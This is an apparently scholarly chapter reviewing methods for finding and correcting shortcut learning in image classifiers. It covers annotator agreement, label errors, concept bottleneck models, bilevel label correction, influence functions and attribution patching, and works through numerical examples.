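Better masks gave larger gains, but even masks that were wrong more often than right helped. With GPT-4o, overall accuracy did not fall. Discarding images until all groups were the same size raised worst-group accuracy further on the knee images, but it greatly lowered overall accuracy and required a group label for every image.

LVLM-VA also improved worst-group accuracy on skin lesions, where colored bandages were the shortcut. The Critic rejected every region outside the lesion, whether or not it contained a bandage. This can remove cues that nobody thought to list, such as shadows. On the knee images, the model could not identify which parts of the joint mattered, so it rejected only the tag. It would probably have missed a shortcut within the joint. Experts may also find it hard to describe a class in words if they learned to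 recognise it by intuition.

In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Chai, Qi and colleagues ask annotators for concepts instead of outlines. Their method, AACA, shows an annotator a misclassified image with a heat map. The annotator names the concept that misled the network and the one it should have used. In one example, a network mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the annotator wrote "camera" as the right clue. AACA then uses an image generator to make pictures of an art studio containing a camera, adds the most useful ones to the training data and retrains the network.

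Crowd workers annotated 240 images from 12 kinds of indoor scene, at $1.35 a task. To limit individual bias, Chai and colleagues screened the workers with a test and kept only the ten most frequent concepts for each scene. Adding 1,500 selected generated pictures raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%, but adding 2,000 without selection lowered it to 85.25%, so filtering mattered as much as annotation.

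When GPT-4 supplied the concepts, accuracy reached only 87.42%. Chai and colleagues suggest that its concepts were too general, for instance "computer" where a person would write "laptop". But GPT-4 listed concepts for each type of scene, while the human annotators looked at the network's mistakes, so the comparison does not show that human annotators are necessary. The study also reports average accuracy but not worst-group accuracy. Cameras do not define an art studio, and a network trained on hundreds of generated studios with cameras could learn a new shortcut.

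### Whether annotators agree

If two radiologists would annotate the same X-ray differently, a correction based on one of them may only reproduce that person's habits. The simplest check is to have two people annotate the same examples and count how often they agree. This can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, because people would then often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

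$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if each person kept their own proportion of answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two reviewers judge whether the highlighted region in each of 100 X-rays is relevant. Both say "irrelevant" for 85 and "relevant" for 5. They disagree on the other ten, with each reviewer saying "relevant" for five of them. They agree on 90% of the X-rays, but each says "irrelevant" 90% of the time, so chance would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they had agreed on 45 "irrelevant" and 45 "relevant" regions and split the other ten the same way, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

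*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that answer questions by searching the web, and uses a language model to grade proposed repairs against a checklist. To validate this grading, a person judged 872 checklist items without seeing the model's grades.

| | Person: pass | Person: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: pass | 683 | 30 |
| Model: fail | 43 | 116 |

The person and the model agreed on 799 items, or 91.6%. Chance alone would produce 71.1% agreement, so kappa is 0.71. Kappa doesn't show that the person overruled 27% of the model's fails but only 4% of its passes. It measures agreement rather than correctness, so two reviewers who share a misconception will score well.

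### Confirming a label that a model proposed

The failed searches that Liang and colleagues collected averaged 73 messages each, too many for people to read unaided at a reasonable pace. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, therefore read each of the 1,243 runs and proposed places where the run might have gone wrong, giving a reason and an error type for each. An annotator then checked each proposal against the run and kept, corrected or discarded it. The researchers chose a model they did not later test, so that no model helped produce the labels used to test it. Only one person annotated each run, so agreement between annotators (kappa) cannot be calculated for these labels.

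A reviewer labeling blind has to search the whole example, while one checking a model's proposal mainly has to decide whether it is plausible. The second reviewer may accept a plausible mistake and may not look for a fault that the model missed. Agreement between reviewers is also less informative when they all start from the same suggestion. If a model identifies the tag as the cause of the error on every X-ray and two radiologists accept this each time, they agree perfectly even if the network used something else on ten of the X-rays.

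In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify the errors in 60 computer-generated plans for disaster response. Three reviewers saw the model's labels and confirmed all 60. The labels may have been right. An automatic check identified the same three plans as the model did as harmless reorderings of the correct steps, but it could not verify the type of error in the other 57. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as assisted review, not independent blind annotation.

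Koebler and colleagues asked 18 people with a background in data science to do both tasks. The participants picked out irrelevant regions from the images and matched the model's choices in 88% of cases. When they read the model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct, they agreed with it in 87% of cases. I see no sign in these figures that participants deferred to the model, though the two questions differed and hospital tags are easy to spot.

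A reviewer who uses proposals can easily test whether they are deferring to them. In an audit set of 100, they could label 20 examples before seeing any proposals, then compare these labels with the ones they confirm later. A colleague could also slip in a few proposals known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

### What wrong labels do to an audit

Wrong labels are common even in well-known datasets. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites a check that found wrong labels on 30% of 1,000 examples from a Google dataset of emotions in text.

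In the thesis, Adebayo tested how label errors distort an audit by flipping test labels, leaving the model unchanged, and measuring the effect on calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a batch of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that batch is 10 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps over all batches, weighted by batch size. On a task of predicting people's income, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by 20% in relative terms, for example from 0.050 to 0.060. In the later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported a change of 20% or more. Across all the datasets they tested, the smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's.

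The effect on accuracy is easy to work out for a task with two classes. If a network is right on a share $a$ of examples and a random share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a repair that raised a group's true accuracy from 10% to 90% would appear to raise it from 18% to 82%. A perfect network would score only 90%.

Real annotation mistakes can be worse than random ones because people make more of them on difficult examples. If the model that proposes labels also relies on the tag, and reviewers don't correct its mistakes, the faulty network will match the wrong labels and look better than it is. The same wrong annotations are then used to correct the network, and Adebayo warns that they would make the updated network worse.

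A second, blind reading is most valuable in the smallest groups, where a single wrong label shifts the measured accuracy most.

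## Rebuilding the network on an expert's concepts and updating it from the audit set

Adebayo's model guiding uses every field of the expert's record. The first step, model carving, rebuilds the network around the expert's concepts. An optimisation then adjusts the rebuilt network and the labels of its training data.

### Carving the network

A concept bottleneck model estimates named concepts and computes its answer from those estimates alone. In the original design, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the model learns the concepts from training examples labeled with them, so radiologists would have to annotate thousands of X-rays. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts an already trained network into a concept bottleneck model, and Adebayo uses this method.

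1. For each concept, collect examples that have it and examples that lack it. For a quantity such as income, collect its values. The examples can come from outside the training data, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images per concept.
2. Run these examples through the network and record the activations $f(x)$ of a late layer. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two kinds of example, or a linear regression for a quantity. Its weights form the concept's direction, $v_j$.
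3. Give every training example a score on every concept:

$$z_j = \frac{f(x)\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}.$$

4. Fit a linear output layer that predicts the answer from the scores, $\hat y = \theta_1 z_1 + \dots + \theta_d z_d$.

If a direction is (1, 2) and an image's activations are (4, 3), the score is (4 + 6) / 5 = 2. The layers that produce the activations don't change, and the coefficients $\theta$ can be inspected. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues converted a skin-lesion network, the concepts with the largest coefficients for "malignant" were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for.

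The second step is unreliable when there are few examples. Adebayo takes the values of quantities from an audit set of at most 150 examples, but the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50 he used has 2,048 activations. With so many weights to adjust, a regression can usually fit any list of 150 incomes exactly, even an invented one. Only testing the direction on further examples can show whether it represents income.

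### The two-level update

The update extends DUTI, the label-correction method by Zhang and colleagues, by adding the importance marks. For an answer that is a single number, such as a credit limit, the software chooses label changes $\delta$ that minimise

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i}|\delta_i| \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i \ell(x_i, y_i+\delta_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac1m\sum_k c_k\,\ell(\tilde x_k,\tilde y_k;\theta) \;+\; \sum_k\sum_j |\theta_j a_{kj} - a_{kj}s_{kj}|$$

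$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell(x_i, y_i+\delta_i;\beta).$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n$ training examples and $k$ over the $m$ audit examples, and $\ell$ is the loss. The four terms do the following:

- **Label changes.** $\delta_i$ is the amount added to the label of training example $i$. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it favours solutions in which most labels stay exactly as they were. A larger $\gamma$ makes changes more expensive.
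- **Fit to the changed labels.** The new labels should still form a pattern that the model can learn.
- **Fit to the expert's labels.** The model should give the expert's answer $\tilde y_k$ on each audit example, and $c_k$ is the expert's confidence in that example.
- **Fit to the expert's marks.** The contribution of concept $j$ to the answer, $\theta_j a_{kj}$, should equal the concept's value $a_{kj}$ times the expert's mark $s_{kj}$, which is −1, 0 or 1.

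The condition underneath is the inner problem, which trains the output layer on the changed labels. The outer problem scores the result. For classification, each $\delta_i$ becomes a set of probabilities over the classes, and the size of a change is how much probability the original class loses.

To improve the labels step by step, the software needs the gradient of the outer total $J$ with respect to $\delta$:

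$$\frac{dJ}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\delta} + \left(\frac{d\theta}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}.$$

$L$ is the inner loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The gradient of $L$ is zero at the solution of the inner problem. Changing a label makes the gradient nonzero, and $H$ determines how far the coefficients must move to return it to zero. Adebayo notes that the direct part, $\partial J/\partial\delta$, is often zero in such problems, but here the penalty on label changes contributes to it. He solves the linear equations for the indirect part with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that avoids inverting $H$.

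Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, rest on the same calculation. They estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining:

$$I = -\nabla_\theta \ell(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\text{train}).$$

Zhang and colleagues show that an influence function for labels is a first-order approximation to a simplified DUTI. The influence function computes the gradient once, at the original labels, while DUTI repeatedly updates the labels and recomputes the gradient. They compared the two methods on 100 points along a wave, 24 of which they had corrupted by flipping one of the wave's peaks. Their three trusted points lay close together on one side of that peak. DUTI flagged points across the whole flipped peak, while influence functions flagged only points near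 the trusted ones and missed half of the errors.

Carving makes these calculations much easier. With three concepts and one output, $H$ is a three-by-three matrix, whereas for a whole ResNet-50 it would have more than 20 million rows, one for each weight. Adebayo also cites evidence that influence functions become unreliable in deep networks.

### A lending example with three concepts

Suppose that a bank's training data hold eight people, one for each combination of high or low income, high or low assets, and college or no college. Each concept scores +1 or −1. The bank's past credit limits, in thousands of dollars, follow the rule

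$$\text{limit} = 5 + 2\times\text{income} + 1\times\text{assets} + 1\times\text{education},$$

so the carved network learns the coefficients 2, 1 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the 5 stay fixed. A graduate with high income and high assets gets $9,000. The expert's record for this person gives a correct limit of $8,000, marks of +1, +1 and 0, and a confidence of 0.8. The loss is squared error and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The table compares the unchanged network with two possible updates.

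| | Unchanged | Education removed | Income and education lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.3, 1, 0.3 |
| This person's limit | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,600 |
| Average label change | $0 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Penalty for label changes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fit to the changed labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit to the expert's label | 0.80 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Fit to the expert's marks | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
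| Total | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.08 |

Removing education satisfies the whole record, because the limit is then right, income and assets raise it, and the degree makes no difference. But the network in the last column has the lowest total, despite setting the limit $400 too low and still giving graduates $600 more than otherwise identical people.

The marks cause this because the fourth term equals $|a_j|\,|\theta_j - s_j|$ for each concept, so a mark of +1 pulls the coefficient towards exactly 1. The expert meant only that income should raise the limit, but the formula penalizes the network for an income coefficient of 2. The meaning of a coefficient of 1 also depends on the units. If the bank recorded limits in hundreds of dollars, the coefficients would be 20, 10 and 10, and the same marks would pull income towards a value of $100 instead of $1,000. Concept scores have arbitrary units too, since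 doubling the length of a direction halves the score.

Scaling every score and the answer to a standard deviation of 1 would make the marks comparable, but they would still conflict with the data, because three uncorrelated concepts with coefficients of 1 would give predictions a standard deviation of about 1.7. A better penalty would apply to coefficients with the wrong sign and to nonzero coefficients where the mark is 0. In the example, the total would then be 0.50 for removing education and 0.78 for the other update. Marks of 0, which an expert gives to shortcuts, work as intended even in the original formula because zero means the same in any unit.

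The linear output layer is also a limit because it uses the same coefficients for everybody. Adebayo lets experts mark each example separately, but if education matters for one applicant and not for another, no single coefficient can satisfy both marks. The fourth term then combines the conflicting marks, giving more weight to those for applicants with larger concept values.

### Whether the marks can act without changing labels

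In the formula as written, the inner problem alone determines the coefficients once the labels are set, so the expert's marks can change a coefficient only by changing training labels. In the lending example, raising one graduate's past limit by $1,000 raises the education coefficient by an eighth. Moving that coefficient from 1 to 0 requires label changes of at least $8,000 in total, or $1,000 per person.

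That makes sense for the bank, whose past limits favoured graduates and were arguably wrong. In the bone-age data, however, every label is correct, so making the output layer rely less on the hospital tag would mean relabelling some correctly labelled X-rays, such as tagged hands from the pre-puberty class. The penalty on label changes discourages this, but any correct labels the update does change could be listed as suspected labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar problem with DUTI. A model can get a trusted item wrong because the model is too simple, has overfitted or has seen too few similar examples, and DUTI will then flag correct labels.

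This conclusion depends on the inner problem having a single solution. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so the marks could determine which fit is used without changing any labels. A linear layer with a few concepts and thousands of training examples normally has only one best fit. Adebayo's formula also includes the coefficients among the outer problem's variables, so the marks would have some direct effect if a program enforced the inner condition only loosely. It would be simpler to put the marks into the inner problem, as Ross and colleagues did with their masks, and leave correct labels unchanged.

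### What goes back to the expert

After the update, the software makes two lists of training examples for the expert to inspect. Suspected labeling errors are those whose label changed by more than a tolerance $\tau_{\text{label}}$. Suspected cases of reliance on a shortcut are those for which

$$\sum_j |\theta_j^{\text{old}} z_{ij} - \theta_j^{\text{new}} z_{ij}| > \tau_{\text{shortcut}},$$

meaning that the concepts' contributions to the answer changed a lot. If the coefficient for "tag" falls from 3 to 0 and nothing else changes, an X-ray with a tag score of 1 changes by 3 and one with a score of 0 doesn't change. But the sum doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate concepts, so a large correction to "growth plates" would also put examples on the list.

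The expert sets a budget $b$, the number of examples they are willing to inspect in a round. If a list is longer than $b$, the software sorts it by the size of the change and returns only the top $b$. DUTI instead starts with a $\gamma$ just low enough to change some labels, then repeatedly halves $\gamma$ and collects the flagged examples until it has more than $b$.

### What the experiments found

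Adebayo fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the bone-age X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds. He also tested model guiding on credit data. For the labeling test, he gave 20% of the training examples wrong labels. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random faulty example above a random sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task and method | Dog breeds | Waterbirds | Bone age | Credit |
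|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding examples where the network relies on a shortcut | | | | |
| Model guiding | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Errors of a simple model | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Finding wrong labels | | | | |
| Model guiding | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 | |
| DUTI | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | |
| Influence functions | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 | |
| Suggesting the right label | | | | |
| Model guiding | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.73 | |
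| DUTI | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | |
| Influence functions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.61 | |

DUTI was slightly better at finding wrong labels on all three datasets, and clearly better at suggesting the right bone-age class. This is consistent with the marks changing correct labels, though the experiment did not test that. Model guiding was better at finding shortcuts, but that comparison was uneven because only model guiding had help from an expert. The baseline trains a simple model and treats its errors as the examples of interest, while model guiding starts from a list of concepts and a carefully annotated audit set.

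Worst-group accuracy also improved:

| Method | Dog breeds | Waterbirds | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.1% | 72.6% | 21.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.7% | 89.2% | 41.3% |
| SSA | 65.3% | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| Model guiding | 85.5% | 93.1% | 73.0% |

Group DRO and SSA both use group labels, though SSA needs them for fewer images. Outperforming both with 25 to 150 annotated examples is impressive, particularly on the X-rays. Adebayo gives a single figure for each result, without a margin of error.

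The chapter has no ablation study that separates the effect of carving from that of the annotations. Carving alone could remove a shortcut. The Waterbirds concepts describe parts of the bird, so a network that computes its answer from them has less access to the background even before the expert marks anything. An ablation study could compare worst-group accuracy after carving alone, after carving and setting the shortcut's coefficient to zero, after an update with the audit labels but no marks, and after the full procedure. If the first two did nearly as well as the full procedure, the label changes and the two-level optimisation would be unnecessary.

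### Concepts missing from the list

A network rebuilt on concepts can use only what those concepts capture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a bottleneck of 170 visual concepts lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. On one set of skin-lesion images, a bottleneck of eight concepts had an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. On a second set, from other sources, the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. The paper describes both skin-lesion results as matching the original, but the second is a considerable loss for a cancer test.

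One remedy is to use a longer list of concepts. Taking 527 concepts from a public database of everyday knowledge and using CLIP to turn each phrase into a direction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%, though CLIP is less useful for medical terms. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead first extracts concepts from the network's representation, then has a multimodal language model name and score them.

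Yuksekgonul and colleagues also propose a hybrid, in which they freeze the fitted concept layer and train a second linear layer directly on the activations to correct its errors. This restored accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%, but the second layer can learn the shortcut again. In ten tests where an object such as a dog appeared with a class during training but not afterwards, they deleted the object's coefficient and scaled up the remaining ones. This raised accuracy by 9 points in the pure concept model and by 6 in the hybrid. Fine-tuning on images without the object raised it by about 20 points.

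People can find concepts to delete without being told the shortcut. In the same study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest coefficients for the affected class and chose which to remove. They took 34 seconds per case on average and raised accuracy from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. This time the hybrid gained almost as much as the pure model, so the damage from the second layer seems to vary. The interface showed participants only the affected class, which gave them an important advantage.

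### Other information in the concept scores

The opposite problem is concept leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. A concept such as "open growth plates" is either present or absent, but its score is a continuous number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the network computes a number for each concept and converts it into a probability. Small differences in that number can encode other information, which the output layer can use.

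If most of the example X-rays with open growth plates also have a hospital tag, the classifier for growth plates will partly detect tags. If the growth-plate and "tag" directions are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.3, a tag that moves the activations 10 units along the tag direction raises the growth-plate score by 3. Even if the expert sets the coefficient for "tag" to zero, the tag will still affect the answer through the growth-plate concept, which looks legitimate.

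Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that good accuracy doesn't rule this out. They replaced the concept directions with meaningless random ones. On CIFAR-100, common methods were only marginally more accurate with real concepts than with the same number of random directions. If a layer's activations vary along only $m$ independent directions, then $m$ random measurements are normally enough to reconstruct them, and the output layer can do whatever the original network did. A short concept list therefore discards information that the task needs, and lengthening it can let nearly everything through.

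They then tested the scores directly on synthetic pictures of colored, textured shapes, where the true concepts are known. Each row of the table corresponds to a source of concept directions. For the last column, they replaced the trained output layer with the correct rule for turning concepts into one of 36 classes, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept directions | Concept accuracy on the task | Final accuracy, trained output layer | Final accuracy, correct rule |
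|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures in a very different style | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Random mistakes largely cancelled out, but the object detector's mistakes were systematic, and the trained output layer hid them completely. Concept examples for an audit should therefore come from the same hospital and the same kind of scanner as the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest checking the match without concept labels, by training a classifier to tell the concept examples from the task's images. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the less accurate the concept scores were on the task, with a correlation above 0.9. An audit set allows a more direct check because the expert has already written down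 the concept values. Engineers can keep some of those records out of the carving step and compare them with the concept scores.

### Removing concepts and retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra) presents CBDebug, which needs less input from the expert and does not change the class labels. The expert only rejects concepts. The software then works in four steps.

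1. It records how strongly each training image activates the rejected concepts.
2. It makes a second copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between labels and rejected concepts. A classifier learns to tell the two copies apart, and an image to which it gives probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled copy gets the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$.
3. It alters some of the low-weight images by mixing in a rejected concept, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.
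4. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

For example, a set of 100 photographs might contain 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. Shuffling the labels would give about 25 of each combination. A waterbird on land then has $\eta$ = 25 / (25 + 5) = 0.83 and a weight of 5, while a waterbird on water has a weight of 0.56. The weights make all four groups count equally without anyone having labelled the backgrounds.

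Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on a post hoc concept bottleneck model and on PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches. Six graduate students in computer science chose the concepts to reject. The second dataset, MetaShift, contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| | Post hoc, Waterbirds | Post hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
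|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Removing concepts alone made the post hoc models worse. They used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and relied on the shortcut more than on useful concepts, so little remained after the removal. Ordinary retraining restored the shortcut through related concepts. After "sea", "harbor" and "lake" were removed, the Waterbirds model used "beach" and "water" instead. Weighting the images accounted for most of the improvement in the post hoc models. On Waterbirds, it reached 55.6% without any altered images.

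These results bear on the ablation missing from Adebayo's chapter. Converting the Waterbirds classifier to a concept model didn't make it robust here, since its worst-group accuracy was 25.8% before anyone gave feedback. But Enouen and Galhotra used a different network and deliberately included backgrounds such as "forest" and "lake" in their concept list, whereas Adebayo's Waterbirds concepts described birds. Whether carving removes a shortcut probably depends on whether the model can still express it through the listed concepts or a leaking score.

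The students mostly agreed about which image patches to reject, with average agreement of 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift, but they often disagreed about concepts expressed in words, where agreement was 51% and 45%. Outcomes also varied, with a standard deviation of 16 points around the 51.9%. When GPT-3.5-turbo chose which concepts to reject, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is still too close to chance to be useful.

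### Influence functions for concepts

*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses influence functions to derive a formula that estimates the model that training without certain concepts would have produced. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses influence functions to approximate an updated model without retraining. These estimates could let an expert preview the effect of rejecting a concept, though the theory assumes a loss with a single minimum.

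In *CLIF*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply influence functions to models that rate restaurant reviews through concepts such as food and service. They gave 100 training reviews obviously wrong labels, which lowered a BERT-based model's accuracy from 71.3% to 68.8%. Setting the weight of those reviews to zero restored accuracy to 71.3%. This shows only that ignoring known errors helps, because they reset the same reviews they had mislabeled. It doesn't support their conclusion that influence functions can identify misleading examples. Adebayo's labeling test is more informative because the method had to find the errors.

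Their score for a single concept has a problem as well. For concept $j$ and one review, it is

$$I_j = \frac{\partial \hat t}{\partial v_j}\;\nabla L^{\top} Q^{-1}\,\nabla L,$$

where $\hat t$ is the prediction, $v_j$ the concept's score, $L$ the loss on that review and $Q$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Everything after the first factor is the same for every concept. The formula therefore ranks concepts exactly as the first factor does, and with a linear output layer that factor is simply the concept's coefficient, which anyone can read off the model. When Sun, Xu and colleagues disrupted the most harmful concept, its score went from −5.67 to −3.21, but they don't report what happened to accuracy.

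*Concept Influence* (2026) estimates which training examples led a network to represent a concept, which can't be determined from coefficients. In the influence-function calculation, it replaces the gradient of the loss on a test example with the gradient of the concept's activation. Applied to a "tag" direction, the method could point a radiologist to the X-rays from which the network learned about the tag, including any whose tags nobody had noticed.

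## Finding responsible filters, heads and weights by switching them off

A list of concepts limits the search to properties that someone has named. Engineers can also switch off components of the original network and see which answers change. This requires only the audit set's target and reference examples.

Most ablations shift a network's scores without changing its answer, so researchers usually record a margin. This is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, both taken before the network converts scores into probabilities. If a tagged X-ray of a sixteen-year-old scores 4 for "pre-puberty", 1 for the correct class, "late puberty", and less for the rest, its margin is −3. An ablation that raises the margin above zero corrects the answer.

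### One component at a time

The simplest experiment is to switch off one filter at a time and record the margin on each image. A filter is a good candidate for correction if switching it off raises the margin on tagged X-rays of older children, say from −3 to 1, and hardly affects the reference examples.

Each test takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one image. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) counts 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50, so testing each one on 100 audit images would take about 2.3 million passes. That many passes is feasible for a small image network but very slow for a large language model.

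Setting weights to zero can also push later activations outside their normal range, and some of the measured effect may come from that. Researchers who study language models often use activation patching instead. They run the network on two matched inputs and replace one component's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. For the bone-age network, the two inputs could be the same X-ray with and without the tag.

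Testing components one at a time fails when they duplicate each other. Suppose filters A and B both detect the tag, and either is enough to make the network answer "pre-puberty". The margin is −3 with both on, stays at −3 with either one off, and rises to 2 with both off. Ablating one filter at a time therefore shows zero effect for each, although together they cause the error.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write the correct name, but ablating all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

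### Estimating the effects from gradients

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced a faster method that estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients. For component $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,(a_i' - a_i),$$

where $F$ is the margin, $a_i$ is the component's activation and $a_i'$ is the value that would replace it, which is zero for an ablation. If the margin rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and the ablation would lower the activation from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, covers every component at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, put the total cost at two forward passes and one backward pass.

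The formula assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from $a_i$ to $a_i'$. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\, 3-a)$ and $a$ is 5. The neuron is off and would stay off if $a$ fell slightly, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. But setting $a$ to zero would raise the neuron's output to 3. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can miss components that matter.

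Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in language models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. For the five components with the largest true effects in each test, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

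Most of this error comes from the way later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term,

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output score with respect to that activation. They also compare the size of this term with the original estimate to flag components whose estimates are unreliable. In one test, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the possible improvement at 28% of the cost. For large changes, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and recompute the derivatives at each. With five steps, the error on GPT-2's name task fell from 18% to 3%. On tasks that involved recalling facts, the error was still between 32% and 64% after the same correction.

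The second-order term would not help with a standard ResNet, because the network is built from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. Its margin is therefore piecewise linear, and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Recomputing the gradient in steps would still help. In the example above, gradients at $a$ = 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would recover at least 2 of the 3 units that the single gradient missed.

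A few exact measurements can also show how wrong the estimates are. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents Guided-AP, which makes 256 exact measurements in each layer. It uses some on a sample of neurons with small, medium and large estimates, and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. It adds the median error in the sample to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't measure. If the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, it would add 0.03. The mean, 0.20, would be far too large for most neurons.

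On Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 14,336 neurons in each of these layers, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring only the components with the largest estimates. But adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order, so it does little to show which components to ablate. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

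A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier inputs and applies it to the component's average effect over many inputs. An audit needs these averages because a repair should work on all the target examples. This version lowered the error by 75% to 79% when models completed factual statements, but it raised one model's error on the name task by 52%. It was also not clearly better at identifying the components with the largest average effects.

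### Learning the scores from random ablations

Shah and colleagues deal with interacting components by ablating many at once. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), produces a separate set of scores for each image.

1. Choose the kind of component, such as filters, and the share to switch off each time, usually 5% or 10%.
2. Ablate a random set of that size, run the image through the network and record the margin. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
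3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were on:

$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if component $i$ was on and 0 if it was off. The coefficient $w_i$ is the component's attribution score for this image. A negative score means that the component lowers the margin, so ablating it should help.

4. Ablate new random sets and check how well the predicted margins correlate with the measured ones.

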